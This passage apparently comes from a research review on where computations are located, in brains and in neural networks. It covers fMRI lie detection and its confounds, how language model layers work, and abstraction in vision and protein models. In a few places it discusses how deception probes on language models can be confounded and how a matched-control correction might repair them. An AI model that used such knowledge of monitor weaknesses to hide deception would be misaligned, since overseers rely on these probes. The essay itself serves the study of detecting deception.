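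Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with specialised areas, because one source can produce signals in many places, as layer 2 of the toy network did for every layer after it. A brain area that determines a choice might likewise send it to other areas, which could use it to prepare the body, discount sensations that the animal causes itself, and learn from the outcome. Angelaki and colleagues argue that their map rules out a model in which only a few systems produce a given behaviour. Recordings cannot support that conclusion, and the researchers also concede that they cannot determine from their data what each system contributes.

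Some recordings suggest that brain regions specialise. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) trained mice to classify tones while the rewards for the two answers changed between blocks of trials. Within a trial, decoders could selectively recover the sound from the auditory cortex and the choice from the secondary motor cortex, which suggests local computation. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex combined the expected reward with the choice. These decoding results show where the variables were easiest to read, but they don't establish where the brain needed them.

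Whether a process looks local or widespread may also depend on whether it is mapped by area or by cell. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, recorded across the brains of mice that had learned to report a change in an ambiguous moving image. Signals that accumulated evidence appeared in most areas, but only in sparse groups of neurons, and those groups drove the activity that prepared the movement. Such a process would seem to be everywhere on a map of areas, even though few of the cells in each area carry it. An experimenter who silenced one area at a time would remove only a small part of it.

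## Can lying be located in the brain?

Brain scans can predict somewhat better than chance whether a person is lying, but much of what the predictors detect also occurs in choices that involve no lie. A detector has discriminant validity if it responds to what it is meant to measure and not to things that accompany it. A lie detector that reacts equally to greed lacks this validity, even if it often identifies lies correctly.

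### Regions linked to lying

An fMRI scan divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres wide, called voxels. In one early experiment, researchers gave people two playing cards, told them to deny having one and admit to having the other, and looked for voxels that were more active during the lies. *fMRI Lie Detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) pooled 23 studies that compared lies with true answers. The regions that recurred were parts of the prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula (cortex folded in behind the temple) and the inferior parietal lobule, towards the back of the head. No region was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

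*Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) pooled 45 studies and found seven clusters in much the same places. But by the paper's own classification, 26 of the studies used only instructed lies, and eight used neither instructed nor natural ones. In some of those eight, participants only judged other people's lies. Agreement across such varied tasks may reflect what they share more than anything specific to deceiving someone.

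The brain regions that are active when people lie are also active when they plan, pay attention, hold information in mind or suppress a habitual response. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* describes the problem of "reverse inference", which is that activity in a region proves a mental process is occurring only if nothing else activates that region. Liars usually have to keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the true one, so a scan may detect this extra effort, as Farah and colleagues point out.

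In two experiments, the supposed signs of lying appeared even when nobody lied. Hakun and colleagues had three people each choose a number and later deny having chosen it. In another condition, the same people only watched numbers appear and made no response. In both conditions, the chosen number produced more prefrontal and parietal activity than the others in all three people. Gamer and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press a button whenever any item appeared. The memorised items produced more activity in prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying. The first experiment had only three participants, but both results suggest that many early studies measured memory or attention.

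Telling the truth is sometimes harder than lying. *fMRI and Lie Detection* (Wagner, Bonnie et al., 2016) describes an experiment by Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton in which people predicted coin flips for money. On some trials they kept the prediction to themselves and afterwards reported whether it had been right, so they could cheat. Among people whose success rates were implausibly high, prefrontal activity rose when they took the chance to lie, and rose even more when they admitted a loss instead. A lie detector based on prefrontal activity would have flagged these honest reports.

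Response times show a similar pattern. In *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* (Shuster and Levy, 2020), 28 people chose between an honest message and a more profitable dishonest one. People who rarely lied were slower when they lied, while people who often lied were slower when they told the truth. A signal of effort could therefore indicate lying in some people and truth-telling in others.

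### The same choice with and without a lie

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, designed a control for these problems. Each participant played two games as a "sender" inside the scanner. On every trial, the sender saw two ways of dividing money with another person, the receiver. Option A might give the sender $10 and the receiver $7, while option B reversed the amounts. The receiver would choose between the options but could not see the amounts, so had to rely on the sender's message.

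In the deception game, the sender chose between "Option A will earn you more money than B" and the reverse, so recommending the selfish option meant lying. In the control game, the sender chose between messages like "I prefer that you choose option A", and so made no claim about the receiver's earnings. The players, options and payoffs were the same. In both games, the researchers told senders that receivers follow the suggestion 78% of the time.

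The wording changed people's behaviour. They recommended the selfish option on 54.6% of trials when this required a lie and on 61.9% when it did not. Those who lied most were not reliably the most selfish in the control game, so people seem to have cared about lying separately from the money.

Lee and colleagues then used scans from the deception game to train a predictor, a weighted sum of activity across the whole brain, much like a linear probe on a network's layer. They trained it on 32 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 33 people in the analysis. For each person, the predictor had to distinguish an average scan of lying from an average scan of truth-telling. It was right for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%).

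The same predictor was also applied to the control game, where nobody could lie. A predictor that detected only lying should have performed at chance there, but this one distinguished selfish choices from generous ones for 23 people, an accuracy of 69.7%. This did not differ significantly from its accuracy in the game that allowed lying. The sample is too small to show that the two accuracies are equal, but the predictor's output also correlated significantly with selfish choices in the control game.

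Single trials were much harder to classify. The AUROC was 0.566 for lies against truths and 0.554 for selfish against generous choices in the control game. When Lee and colleagues mixed lies with choices that were selfish but not deceptive, the predictor distinguished them no better than chance. Without the control game, the predictor would have appeared to detect lying.

### Dual-goal tuning

A predictor that responds to selfishness may still contain some information about lying. To extract it, Lee and colleagues developed "dual-goal tuning", which asks the predictor to detect deception while holding it to chance on the control game. They first train the weights on the deception game as usual. Then they subtract the part of the weights that would also predict selfish choices:

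b′ = b − k × [(b · C) / (C · C)] × C

Here b is the list of original weights, one per voxel, and b′ is the corrected list. C lists how strongly each voxel's activity varies with selfish choices in the control game. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. k sets how much to subtract, and the researchers tune it so that the predictor does no better than chance on the control game in people it was not trained on.

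Suppose the brain had only two voxels. A truthful or generous choice leaves both at 0, a selfish choice without a lie raises them to (1, 1), and a lie raises them to (3, 1). Ordinary training might give the predictor weights of (3, 1). A lie scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 and a merely selfish choice scores 4, so the predictor responds to both. With C = (1, 1) and k = 1, the correction subtracts (4/2) × (1, 1) = (2, 2), which leaves weights of (1, −1). A lie now scores 2 and a merely selfish choice scores 0.

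Both voxels respond to selfishness, so an experimenter who tried to clean up the predictor by deleting "selfish" voxels would have to delete both and would lose the lie as well. The information about lying is in the difference between them. Lee and colleagues tried deleting regions on the real data, along with two other standard corrections, and found that these removed the selfishness signal only by sacrificing accuracy on lies. Dual-goal tuning did much better on single trials:

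| Test on single trials | Ordinary predictor | After dual-goal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lies against truths (AUROC) | 0.566 | 0.560 |
| Correlation with selfish choices in the control game | 0.084 | −0.007 |
| Lies against merely selfish choices (AUROC) | no better than chance | 0.533 |

The last row is the best evidence that some of the signal is specific to the deception game, because the corrected predictor had to succeed at something new. But the effect is tiny, with a score close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. The trials in each pair also come from different games with different messages, so the signal could reflect checking whether a message is true. Lee and colleagues accept that the remaining signal may not be unique to deception.

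They also mapped the signal by training a separate decoder on each small ball of 33 voxels across the brain. Before the correction, decoders succeeded in many places, including the left occipital pole, part of the primary visual cortex, and the superior frontal gyrus, along the top of the frontal lobe. After the correction, the visual cortex no longer significantly predicted lying. The superior frontal gyrus still did, as did the superior anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

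Lee and colleagues conclude that the visual signal came entirely from processes other than deception. This is likely but not certain, since a weak signal can also fall below the threshold for significance. The visual signal may have come from how carefully people inspected the payoffs. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* (Volz, Vogeley and colleagues, 2015) suggests this explanation for visual activity in a similar game.

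The matched control separated the visual regions from the frontal ones because it changed whether the choice involved a lie while keeping the payoffs the same. A finer map of the deception game alone would have located both more precisely without showing that they differed. Deception probes on language models can fail in much the same way as the uncorrected predictor. An investigator could apply the same correction to a linear probe, given a task in which the model pursues the same goal without having to say anything false.

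Even a region that passes this test may not compute the lie, because it may receive the decision from elsewhere, as many regions of the mouse brain may receive choices. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is often more active during lies, but causal evidence suggests that it helps people resist lying. Shuster and Levy cite findings that damage to it makes people give less weight to honesty and more to self-interest. Stimulating it made people more honest when honesty and self-interest conflicted.

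### Motive, intention and falsehood

The brain may have separate signals for the falsehood of a lie, the reason for telling it and the intention to mislead. In *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, Kim and Kim (2021) studied the reason. They had 36 people report which side of a screen had more dots. On some trials, a wrong answer could earn points that would shorten an unpleasant noise for the participant, for a stranger or for both.

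Kim and Kim trained a classifier on activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobe, to distinguish chances to lie for oneself from chances to lie for the stranger. It classified 71 of the 72 scans correctly (98.61%). That figure is probably too high, because the final classifier averaged weights from several rounds of training in which all the scans had been used. Kim and Kim then applied the classifier to trials where a lie would benefit both people. It classified 17 people's scans as selfish and 19 as altruistic, although the two groups lied about equally often.

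So the likely motive could be decoded even where behaviour was the same. But Kim and Kim did not train a decoder to tell lies from truths, and their scans also included trials on which people could have lied but stayed honest. In the game with matched payoffs, a weak signal for lying remained after the part it shares with selfishness was removed. Together, the two studies suggest that motive and falsehood can be decoded separately, though nobody has shown this in the same people with the same task. A detector trained on selfish lies might therefore miss a lie told out of kindness.

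A person can also deceive without saying anything false, by telling the truth to someone who expects a lie. Volz and colleagues looked for such cases by asking senders, after each message, which option they expected the receiver to choose. When the players' interests conflicted, senders expected the receiver to disbelieve 59% of their true messages. Compared with honest messages, these deceptive truths increased activity in much the same brain regions as plain lies, including the right temporo-parietal junction, a region behind the ear that is active when people think about what others believe.

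That would make the intention to mislead more visible than the falsehood, but the evidence is thin. The cluster at the temporo-parietal junction for deceptive truths was only six voxels. Shuster and Levy found the opposite pattern in an area with the same name, which was more active during truthful messages than during lies, although the two studies' peaks were not close together. In their task, activity there also varied with how much the receiver stood to lose. The region may represent the other person's situation in general, which a liar and a considerate truth-teller both have to think about.

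### What scanners and laboratory lies leave out

fMRI is too slow to show which region represented a lie first. Each voxel also pools a large number of neurons, and a sparse group that carried the lie could disappear in the average. The measurements are not very repeatable either. Meier and colleagues cite an average reliability of 0.397 when people repeat a task in the scanner, well below the usual standard for a good measure.

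Results for groups also transfer poorly to individuals. Farah and colleagues describe a mock-crime study by Kozel and colleagues in which everyone denied the crime. The scan flagged everyone who had committed it, but also 67% of those who had not. Small tricks can also defeat a detector. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when people made imperceptible finger or toe movements in response to irrelevant items. US courts refused to admit fMRI lie detection in a murder trial and a fraud case in 2012.

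The signal may also depend on whether the liar expects to be detected. *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* reports an experiment in which people answered questions in a scanner after a mock theft, sometimes believing that a lie detector was on and sometimes that it was off. Activity in the left temporal pole and around the right hippocampus increased during lies only when participants thought the detector was on. Part of the activity attributed to lying may therefore be a response to the risk of exposure, which is usually low in a laboratory but can be very high outside it.

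Newer experiments are less artificial. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Loss contexts enhance dorsolateral prefrontal interpersonal neural synchrony*, recorded brain activity from two people while one gave the other helpful or misleading advice face to face. But in most such tasks, including the paired games, the experimenter still decides which false statements participants can make. Outside the laboratory, a liar also has to decide whom to deceive, when, and what to say.

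## Do language models process text in ordered stages?

Language models process text in roughly ordered stages. Early layers join pieces of words, middle layers build information about what the text means, and later layers turn that information into a prediction of the next token. Researchers have good evidence for the first stage and for the overall order, but they disagree about how much the later layers do. The depth at which each stage begins also varies between models.

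### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time from language models, so that the residual stream passed unchanged to the next layer. In a separate experiment, they swapped two adjacent layers, for example running layer 11 before layer 10. They repeated both experiments throughout four GPT-2 models and four models from Pythia, a family of open research models, and compared the next-token predictions with those of the intact models.

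Models with a layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers lost less. The main exception was deleting the first layer, which left the model spreading its prediction over many unrelated tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models but not in GPT-2. Deleting a layer in between usually had little effect, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

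Swapping middle layers does not ruin the output, so each one does not need the exact result of the layer before it. They seem to work partly in parallel, each adding something to the residual stream that depends little on its immediate neighbour. A computation there is therefore probably spread over several layers. But these figures are averages over ordinary text, and lies would make up very few of the million tokens in the test, so a layer that mattered only when a model lied could look dispensable.

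### The four stages

Lad and colleagues used these results and several other measurements to propose that language models work in four stages. The table illustrates the stages with a simplified example, in which a model has to continue "The Statue of Liberty is in".

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Separate tokens with little context | Words and names represented as units | "Statue", "of" and "Liberty" become one landmark |
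| Feature engineering | Those units | Features of their meaning | The landmark's location becomes available |
| Prediction ensembling | Features of meaning | A rough ranking of possible next tokens | "New" rises towards the top |
| Residual sharpening | The rough ranking | The final probabilities | Unsuitable tokens drop and the model's confidence changes |

The damage from deleting the first layer is one sign of detokenization. Another is that early layers attend disproportionately to the five preceding tokens, where the other pieces of a word would be. Lad and colleagues also gave Pythia 2.8B words that its tokenizer splits into four pieces. An attention head in an early layer moved information from the earlier pieces to the last one, but did not show the same pattern when the four tokens did not form a word.

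The paper's evidence for a feature engineering stage comes mostly from other researchers' experiments. Probes for places and dates improve fastest in the first half of a model, and interventions on sentiment and truth also work best there. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction in this region, but that is weak evidence because the lens works poorly on early layers.

About halfway through the network, the logit lens's predictions start to approach the final output much faster. "Prediction neurons", each of which raises the scores of a particular set of tokens, also become common, and their number peaks at about 85% of depth. Lad and colleagues trained probes on these neurons to tell whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that combined several neurons were more accurate than any single-neuron probe, and sometimes more accurate than the model itself. This is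 the evidence for an "ensemble", in which many components contribute to the output together. It shows that the information is spread across neurons, but not that the network combines it as the probe does.

In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. The feed-forward blocks also make their largest additions there. The term "sharpening" does not always fit these layers, because in some Pythia models they made the final prediction less certain.

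Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once. Their curves also average over many tokens, and a particular task, such as recalling a fact, may follow a different pattern. The halfway turn is also clearer in some tests than in others; Brothers and colleagues found a gradual change in GPT-2 XL. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, add that a fall in attention to nearby tokens may only mean that attention has moved to more distant text. This alone does not show that models have finished combining context.

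### How a model assembles a word

Detokenization now has much more direct evidence. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word. If the two are similar, the model has put the word back together.

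Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, successfully combines "po" + "or" into a word but largely fails with "err" + "or". Failure affects what the model writes next. For the best-assembled fifth of the splits, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst fifth. After "advance" + "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

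To find where the assembly happens, Busigin and Pinter patched activity between pairs of words that share a piece. "Poor" and "error" share their last piece, so any difference between them at that position must come from the first piece through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run closed 53% of the gap to a well-assembled "poor". Patching any earlier component had no effect.

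"Folder" ("fo" + "lder") and "food" ("fo" + "od") gave the opposite result because they share their first piece. Copying layer 1's attention output between such words closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings a signal from the first piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the second. As a check, the researchers copied the same attention output between ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure, so the effect mostly involves assembling words from pieces.

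These experiments come close to showing where a model computes something, since they identify both inputs and the step that combines them. But the feed-forward blocks of the next few layers also contribute, so the computation spans several layers, and longer words need more of them. Patching the whole vector at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words.

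The same two steps occurred in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, within roughly the first 6–30% of layers. The number of layers depended on positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens. The six models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, closed 80% of the gap within one to five layers. Five models with older designs, which learn a separate vector for each position in the text, took five to ten layers. The twelfth model uses a third type of encoding and fell between the two groups.

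Size mattered much less. The Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) both reached the 80% mark at layer 3. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share their training data and tokenizer, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached the mark at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which learns its positional encoding, reached it at layer 5. The two models also differ in size, though, and Busigin and Pinter have not tested their explanation directly. They could do so by training two models that differ only in positional encoding. Their method also leaves out rare names and technical terms that are never a single token, because these have no intact version to compare with.

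At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, a linear probe trained on isolated words predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether assembly would succeed, and it scored 0.91 on new words inside natural sentences. In deeper layers, its accuracy in sentences fell well below that of a probe trained on sentences, because the vector contained more information from the context. A deception probe trained on short, isolated statements could fail in the same way on a long conversation.

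### Do later layers compute anything new?

A model with 80 layers could in principle reason in 80 steps, with each layer building on the last. Csordás and colleagues looked for signs of this in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mostly on mathematics problems.

They first measured the cosine similarity between each layer's addition and the residual stream it joins. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If the residual stream is (3, 0), a layer that adds (0, 1) writes something new and scores 0. Adding (−1, 0) erases part of what is there and scores −1, and adding (1, 0) strengthens it and scores 1. In Llama 3.1 70B, most layers in the first half tended to erase, and the layers switched sharply to strengthening around the middle. The additions also became much smaller relative to the residual stream, except in the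 last few layers.

This measure can understate how much new content a layer adds. A layer that added (1, 1) would score about 0.71 and seem mainly to strengthen old content, although half of its addition is new. Csordás and colleagues therefore also skipped layers and measured how much the additions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, although it still changed the output. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping almost any layer in the second half barely affected later tokens. Late layers thus seem mostly to adjust the prediction at the current token, so a plan that must last several tokens more probably depends on the first half.

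Across 20 examples at each level, the average depth of the influential layers stayed about the same as mathematics problems became more difficult or factual questions required more steps. The architecture may not be the cause, because in an exploratory test with four examples, small transformers that the researchers had trained only on mathematics did use more layers for later steps.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the same turning point in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. They defined it in three ways: where cosine similarity turns positive, where the logit lens has come halfway to the final prediction, and where its top five tokens begin to overlap with the final five. The table gives the results on school mathematics problems as a percentage of depth. (The two smallest models are versions with extra training on mathematics.)

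| Parameters | Layers | Similarity turns positive | Lens is halfway to the final prediction | Top five tokens begin to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models of all sizes use a stable share of their depth. The table supports this only loosely, since the first measure ranges from 43% to 73%. The result also depends heavily on the measure. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the turning point is just before the middle by one measure and close to the end by another. In one small model with extra training in reasoning, the second measure put the turning point at 7%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable.

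They also found that models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not consistently use more of their depth than ordinary versions. The benefit of that training probably comes from the written steps.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) gives a different picture. It examines four models with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that works better on early layers because it has a separately trained translation for each layer. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, over 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the" and "of", and the model's final prediction was different in about 80% of those cases. Gupta and colleagues describe the early predictions as guesses that the model later refines. But the guesses may come partly from the lens, which is trained to match the final output and so would learn to favour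 common words whenever a layer gave it little information.

Their test on multiple-choice questions does not depend on the lens. They took the vector at the answer position while the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and patched it into a run in which the model had to answer A, B, C or D. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they patched a layer past a point near the middle, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. By then the patched vector already carried a set of possible answers, and the remaining layers did not replace it. The experiment shows where the set becomes fixed, but the choice within the set could happen in other layers. In the tuned lens readings, the leading option often kept changing in the second half of the model.

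Some tokens also become predictable in earlier layers than others. When an answer has several tokens, as "New York City" does, the first tends to become predictable in a later layer than the rest. Words like "the" become predictable in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. Gupta and colleagues infer that models use more depth for harder choices. This need not contradict the finding that difficulty makes no difference, because the two groups measured different things, and an answer can become readable in an early layer while later layers keep working as usual.

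Most of the evidence therefore favours refinement in the second half, at least in models trained on general text. But the word "refinement" may understate the effect when only two answers are left, because a small shift in probability from "true" to "false" can turn an honest answer into a false one.

### Matching layers to brain activity

The brain also needs time to process a word, so it may go through something like a model's sequence of layers. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They gave GPT-2 XL the same story and trained linear models to predict the patients' brain activity from each of its 48 layers. The predictions covered different moments before and after each word began, and the researchers noted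 when each layer's predictions were best.

Deeper layers best matched later brain activity. The correlation between a layer's number and the time when it best matched brain activity was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language region in the frontal lobe, and 0.93 in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe. In the temporal pole, the first layer matched best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last about 400 milliseconds after. The researchers found no clear order in an area close to the early auditory cortex. They also built artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in varying proportions, and these produced a weaker order than the real ones.

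The sequence unfolded over time within a single brain area. Deeper layers of the model therefore correspond to later moments, not necessarily to higher regions of the cortex. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a local circuit may recirculate its activity, doing over time what a transformer does across layers.

Training seems to be necessary for this match. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models with magnetic recordings from three people who each heard ten hours of audiobooks. Averaged over nine of the models, the correlation between depth and timing was 0.99. That figure overstates the match, since it comes from only nine layers per model and averaging removes much of the noise, but each of the nine models also showed the effect separately. Untrained versions did not show it. Within the Pythia family,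 the correlation rose from 0.44, which was not significant, in the smallest model to 0.96 in the largest. In another model, it rose from 0.19 with no preceding words to 0.93 with a context of 1,000. Non-transformer models showed the same order, so it does not depend on the transformer architecture.

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, try to explain why middle layers usually predict brain activity best. They argue that models first build up abstract features and then narrow them down to a prediction. They measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which its vectors vary. Points along a curled wire, for instance, have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of 1. In OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model, the match with the fMRI scans of three listeners peaked at layer 17, where the error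 in predicting the next token from each layer also began to fall steeply. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

A later, larger study, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), tested six language models and three speech models against fMRI and electrode recordings. In the language models, the layer that best predicted brain activity was 40–70% of the way through the network, while the last layer was always the best at predicting the next token. Across all nine models, a layer's match with fMRI correlated more strongly with its intrinsic dimension (0.72) than with its prediction error (−0.53, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation).

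High dimension alone does not make a layer good at predicting brain activity. Random features with a higher dimension than a model layer that predicts well had a correlation of only about 0.04 with fMRI activity, while the layers that predict well exceeded 0.1. But when Cheng and colleagues trained one layer of a speech model to predict fMRI activity better, its dimension rose and it encoded more information about meaning. This result supports the idea that models have a phase in which they build abstract features, although the researchers cannot say which features make the predictions work.

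A good match shows that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can predict a pattern of brain activity. The model and the brain might still compute the shared information in different ways, and Cheng and Antonello caution against inferring brain mechanisms from similarity alone. The participants also did nothing but listen. These studies therefore give no reason to pair the frontal regions active during lies with particular layers of a model.

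### From one model to another

The order of processing is more consistent across models than its location. All twelve models in the Word Factory study assembled words early, by the same two steps, but they reached the 80% mark for two-piece words anywhere from layer 1 to layer 10.

Relative depth is a better guide than layer number to which layers correspond across models, at least when the models are closely related. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict every layer of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from every layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 7 of 28 in the small model would roughly match layer 12 of 48 in the large one. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. These maps could miss a rare ability that only the larger model has, because missing it would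 add little to the average error.

The relative depth of a stage can differ widely between model families. Brain similarity peaked at layer 17 of 24 in OPT-1.3B (71% of depth) but at layer 13 of 32 in Pythia 6.9B (41%). *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the best-matching layer also moves relatively earlier as models grow. The largest models in any of these studies have about 70 billion parameters, so applying the pattern to bigger ones is an extrapolation. A stage's location in one model is a reasonable first guess for another model in the same family. An investigator would have to measure it again in an unrelated model, because the gap between 41% and 71% of depth covers 24 layers in an 80-layer network.

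## Where do vision and scientific models form abstract variables?

Vision and scientific models usually represent local detail in earlier layers than variables that combine many parts of the input. The layer where a variable is easiest to read depends on the architecture and the training objective, and is often not the last layer. Scientists can measure many of these variables, such as the distance between two parts of a protein, so they can test claims about what each layer represents more strictly than most research on language models can.

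### From edges to objects

The idea that networks progress from edges to objects comes from convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s. The first layer of such a network slides small filters across an image, and each later layer applies new filters to the previous layer's output. A first-layer unit responds to a patch a few pixels wide, while a late-layer unit can respond to much of the image. Early filters learn to detect lines and curves, and later ones respond to faces and whole objects.

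*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test of this progression, in which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear probes on the layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that recognises objects. The probes' errors fell steadily with depth. The training objective makes this likely, because the last layer is itself a linear classifier of objects, so training pushes the earlier layers to make object categories easy to separate. A property that the network is not trained to output need not become steadily easier to decode with depth.

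The progression resembled the brain's ventral stream so closely that neuroscientists adopted these networks as models of it, matching successive layers to successive areas. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) tested whether the match extends to learning. Three macaques learned to distinguish eight objects, including a dog, a chair and a car, seen from random angles against random backgrounds. The researchers then compared activity in their inferior temporal cortex with that of three macaques without this training, while all six simply looked at pictures.

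The typical recording site was 63% more selective for particular objects in trained animals than in untrained ones, and activity across sites grouped the images by object more strongly. Network models of the ventral stream changed in similar ways when trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. The trained and untrained animals were different individuals, and the similarity to the models does not show that the brain learns by gradient descent. Decoders could also distinguish the objects using activity from the untrained animals, so training seems to have strengthened variables that this late area already represented.

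### Vision transformers

A convolutional network needs several layers to combine distant parts of an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so attention can connect any two patches in the first layer. In 2021, Maithra Raghu and colleagues found that vision transformers use information from the whole image earlier than convolutional networks do, and that the layers of a vision transformer are more alike than those of a convolutional network. The architecture therefore does not require a vision transformer to detect edges first.

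Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, looked for the traditional order, boundaries before depth, in ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer trained only to classify images. For each image patch, one linear probe predicted whether it contained an object's boundary, and another predicted how far away that part of the scene was. Boundaries are visible locally, but judging distance requires cues from the wider image, such as perspective and the relative sizes of objects. Average precision in the table measures how well the boundary probe ranks boundary patches above others, and 1 is perfect.

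| Layer | Boundaries (average precision) | Distance (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.456 | 1.127 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.076 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.878 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.992 m |

Sanghavi places the peak for boundaries at layer 5 and the peak for distance at layer 8, and treats the gap as evidence of a hierarchy. But the distance probe's error is the same at layers 5 and 8, to the nearest millimetre. The probes' improvement across layers is better evidence. By layer 3, the boundary probe has made 96% of its total improvement and the distance probe only 20%. By layer 4, the distance probe has made 95% of its improvement, with an error of 0.887 metres. Boundaries become readable first in this model, but the gap is closer to one layer than to three.

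Sanghavi also swapped the distance signal between pairs of images, along the single direction that the probe reads. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained in the probe's reading at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer. Later layers may instead represent distance along a different direction. Each layer has its own probe, so the effect could fade even if the swapped signal stayed in the residual stream. The experiments did not measure whether the network's classification changed, so, as Sanghavi acknowledges, they do not show that it uses distance at all.

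*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a similar order in a broader survey of 200 features in every layer of three vision transformers, about 6,600 in total. Features for simple properties such as colour appeared in early layers, and features for objects became more prominent in later ones. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the space between two objects, and others to geometric constructs such as vanishing points. An investigator could therefore examine the right layer and still not recognise the abstract variable there.

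*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) traced the features that contribute to a classification and found that perceptual features, such as textures, dominate at every depth. The share of object and abstract features grows only gradually with depth.

Finding the right position in the image can also be difficult. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) matched named concepts to places in an image. In convolutional networks, concepts for object parts usually appeared on those parts. In ViT-B/16, the same concepts were spread across the image and often appeared on the background. Attention mixes information between patches at every layer, so a patch's vector can contain information about things far outside the patch.

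Models that answer questions about images have a critical range of layers, but its location varies between models. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) disrupted a few neighbouring layers at a time. Performance fell most around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in OneVision. Removing the image in the first or last layers had no effect. All three models seem to combine images and text in intermediate layers.

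### Protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Protein language models are transformers that learn to predict hidden or upcoming residues, much as text models predict words. Most of them see only sequences during training, so anything they represent about shape must come from patterns in those sequences.

Joeres and colleagues tested 13 of these models on 15 tasks. They trained simple probes on every layer to predict properties such as a protein's melting temperature, its location in the cell, and whether a residue belongs to a coil or a strand. The last layer gave the best linear probe in only 21% of the 186 combinations of model and task.

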